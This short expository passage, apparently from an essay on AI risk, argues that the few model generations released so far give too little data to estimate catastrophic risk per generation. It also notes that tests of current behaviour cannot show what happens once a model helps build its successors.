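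Companies release a few major models a year, so there have been few generations so far, and getting through the next ten does not require a failure rate as low as one in a billion. But this also leaves few trials from which to estimate the risk. Even if each generation carried the same, independent risk, ten generations without a disaster would show, with 95% confidence, only that the risk per generation is below about 26%. Companies can run millions of tests on each model, but these measure its current behaviour, and most cannot measure what will happen after it has helped to build its successors.
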